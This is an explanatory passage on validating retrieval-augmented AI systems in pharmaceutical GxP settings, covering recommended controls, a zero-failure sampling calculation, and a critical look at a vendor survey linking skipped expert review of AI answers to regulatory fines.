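The system has not yet been tested. The planned evaluation would compare it with plain prompting and ordinary retrieval, using experts' own analyses as a reference, and measure how long reviewers take. Review time matters because an answer that takes as long to verify as to look up saves no work.

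### Controls in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers validate their computer systems, which means documenting evidence that each system does its job reliably. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, the consultant Ulrich Köllisch argues that companies can extend existing frameworks to retrieval-augmented generation. ("GxP" is shorthand for the industry's good-practice rules.) Köllisch mentions GAMP 5, an industry guide to computer systems, and ICH Q9(R1), an international guideline on managing quality risks. Köllisch's recommendations are professional advice, not a regulator's requirements for these systems:

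- keep a register of approved model versions;
- control who can use the system and which sources each person can see;
- apply data controls at every stage, from loading the documents to writing the answer;
- test performance according to the risk involved, and keep monitoring it in use;
- keep records that link each answer to its original sources.

The company should repeat its tests after adopting a new edition of a standard, a different embedding model or an updated language model, because any of these changes could alter the answers.

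The same question can also produce different answers at different times, so a tester can't just compare the output with one expected text. Köllisch suggests statistical methods like those that companies already use to validate visual inspection, which also varies. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong, a company would need 299 correct answers in a row. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting *n* correct answers in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. With only 100 correct answers in a row, the company could show that the error rate is probably below 3%.

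This calculation is valid only if the test questions resemble the ones staff will ask and the graders notice every mistake. If each test question comes from a single passage, even 299 correct answers would be little evidence of how often the system misses exceptions.

### Do unchecked answers lead to fines?

Many companies appear to skip expert review. A survey of sustainability, compliance, safety and legal staff at multinational companies found that 40% of compliance teams act on regulatory guidance from AI "always or often" without expert review (Wright, 2026, *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it*). According to EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026), the company behind the survey is Enhesa, which sells regulatory information. Hodge (2026), apparently citing the same survey in *Compliance teams failing to check their own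 AI outputs, says report*, writes that teams that skip checks are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine.

This is a correlation, so the headline in EHS Today goes too far in presenting the fines as a result of skipping review. An understaffed team might skip reviews and also miss filing deadlines. A company with plants in many countries must follow more rules and has more reason to use AI. Some of the fines may also have been unrelated to AI answers. "Three times as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, and how much a company should spend on review depends heavily on which it is.

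Enhesa also has a commercial interest in the finding. Slides by Rolim (2025), its legal innovation manager, promote compliance services that combine AI with human expertise. Better evidence would come from tracing individual fines to the answers that caused them, or from comparing similar teams before and after some of them introduced expert review.
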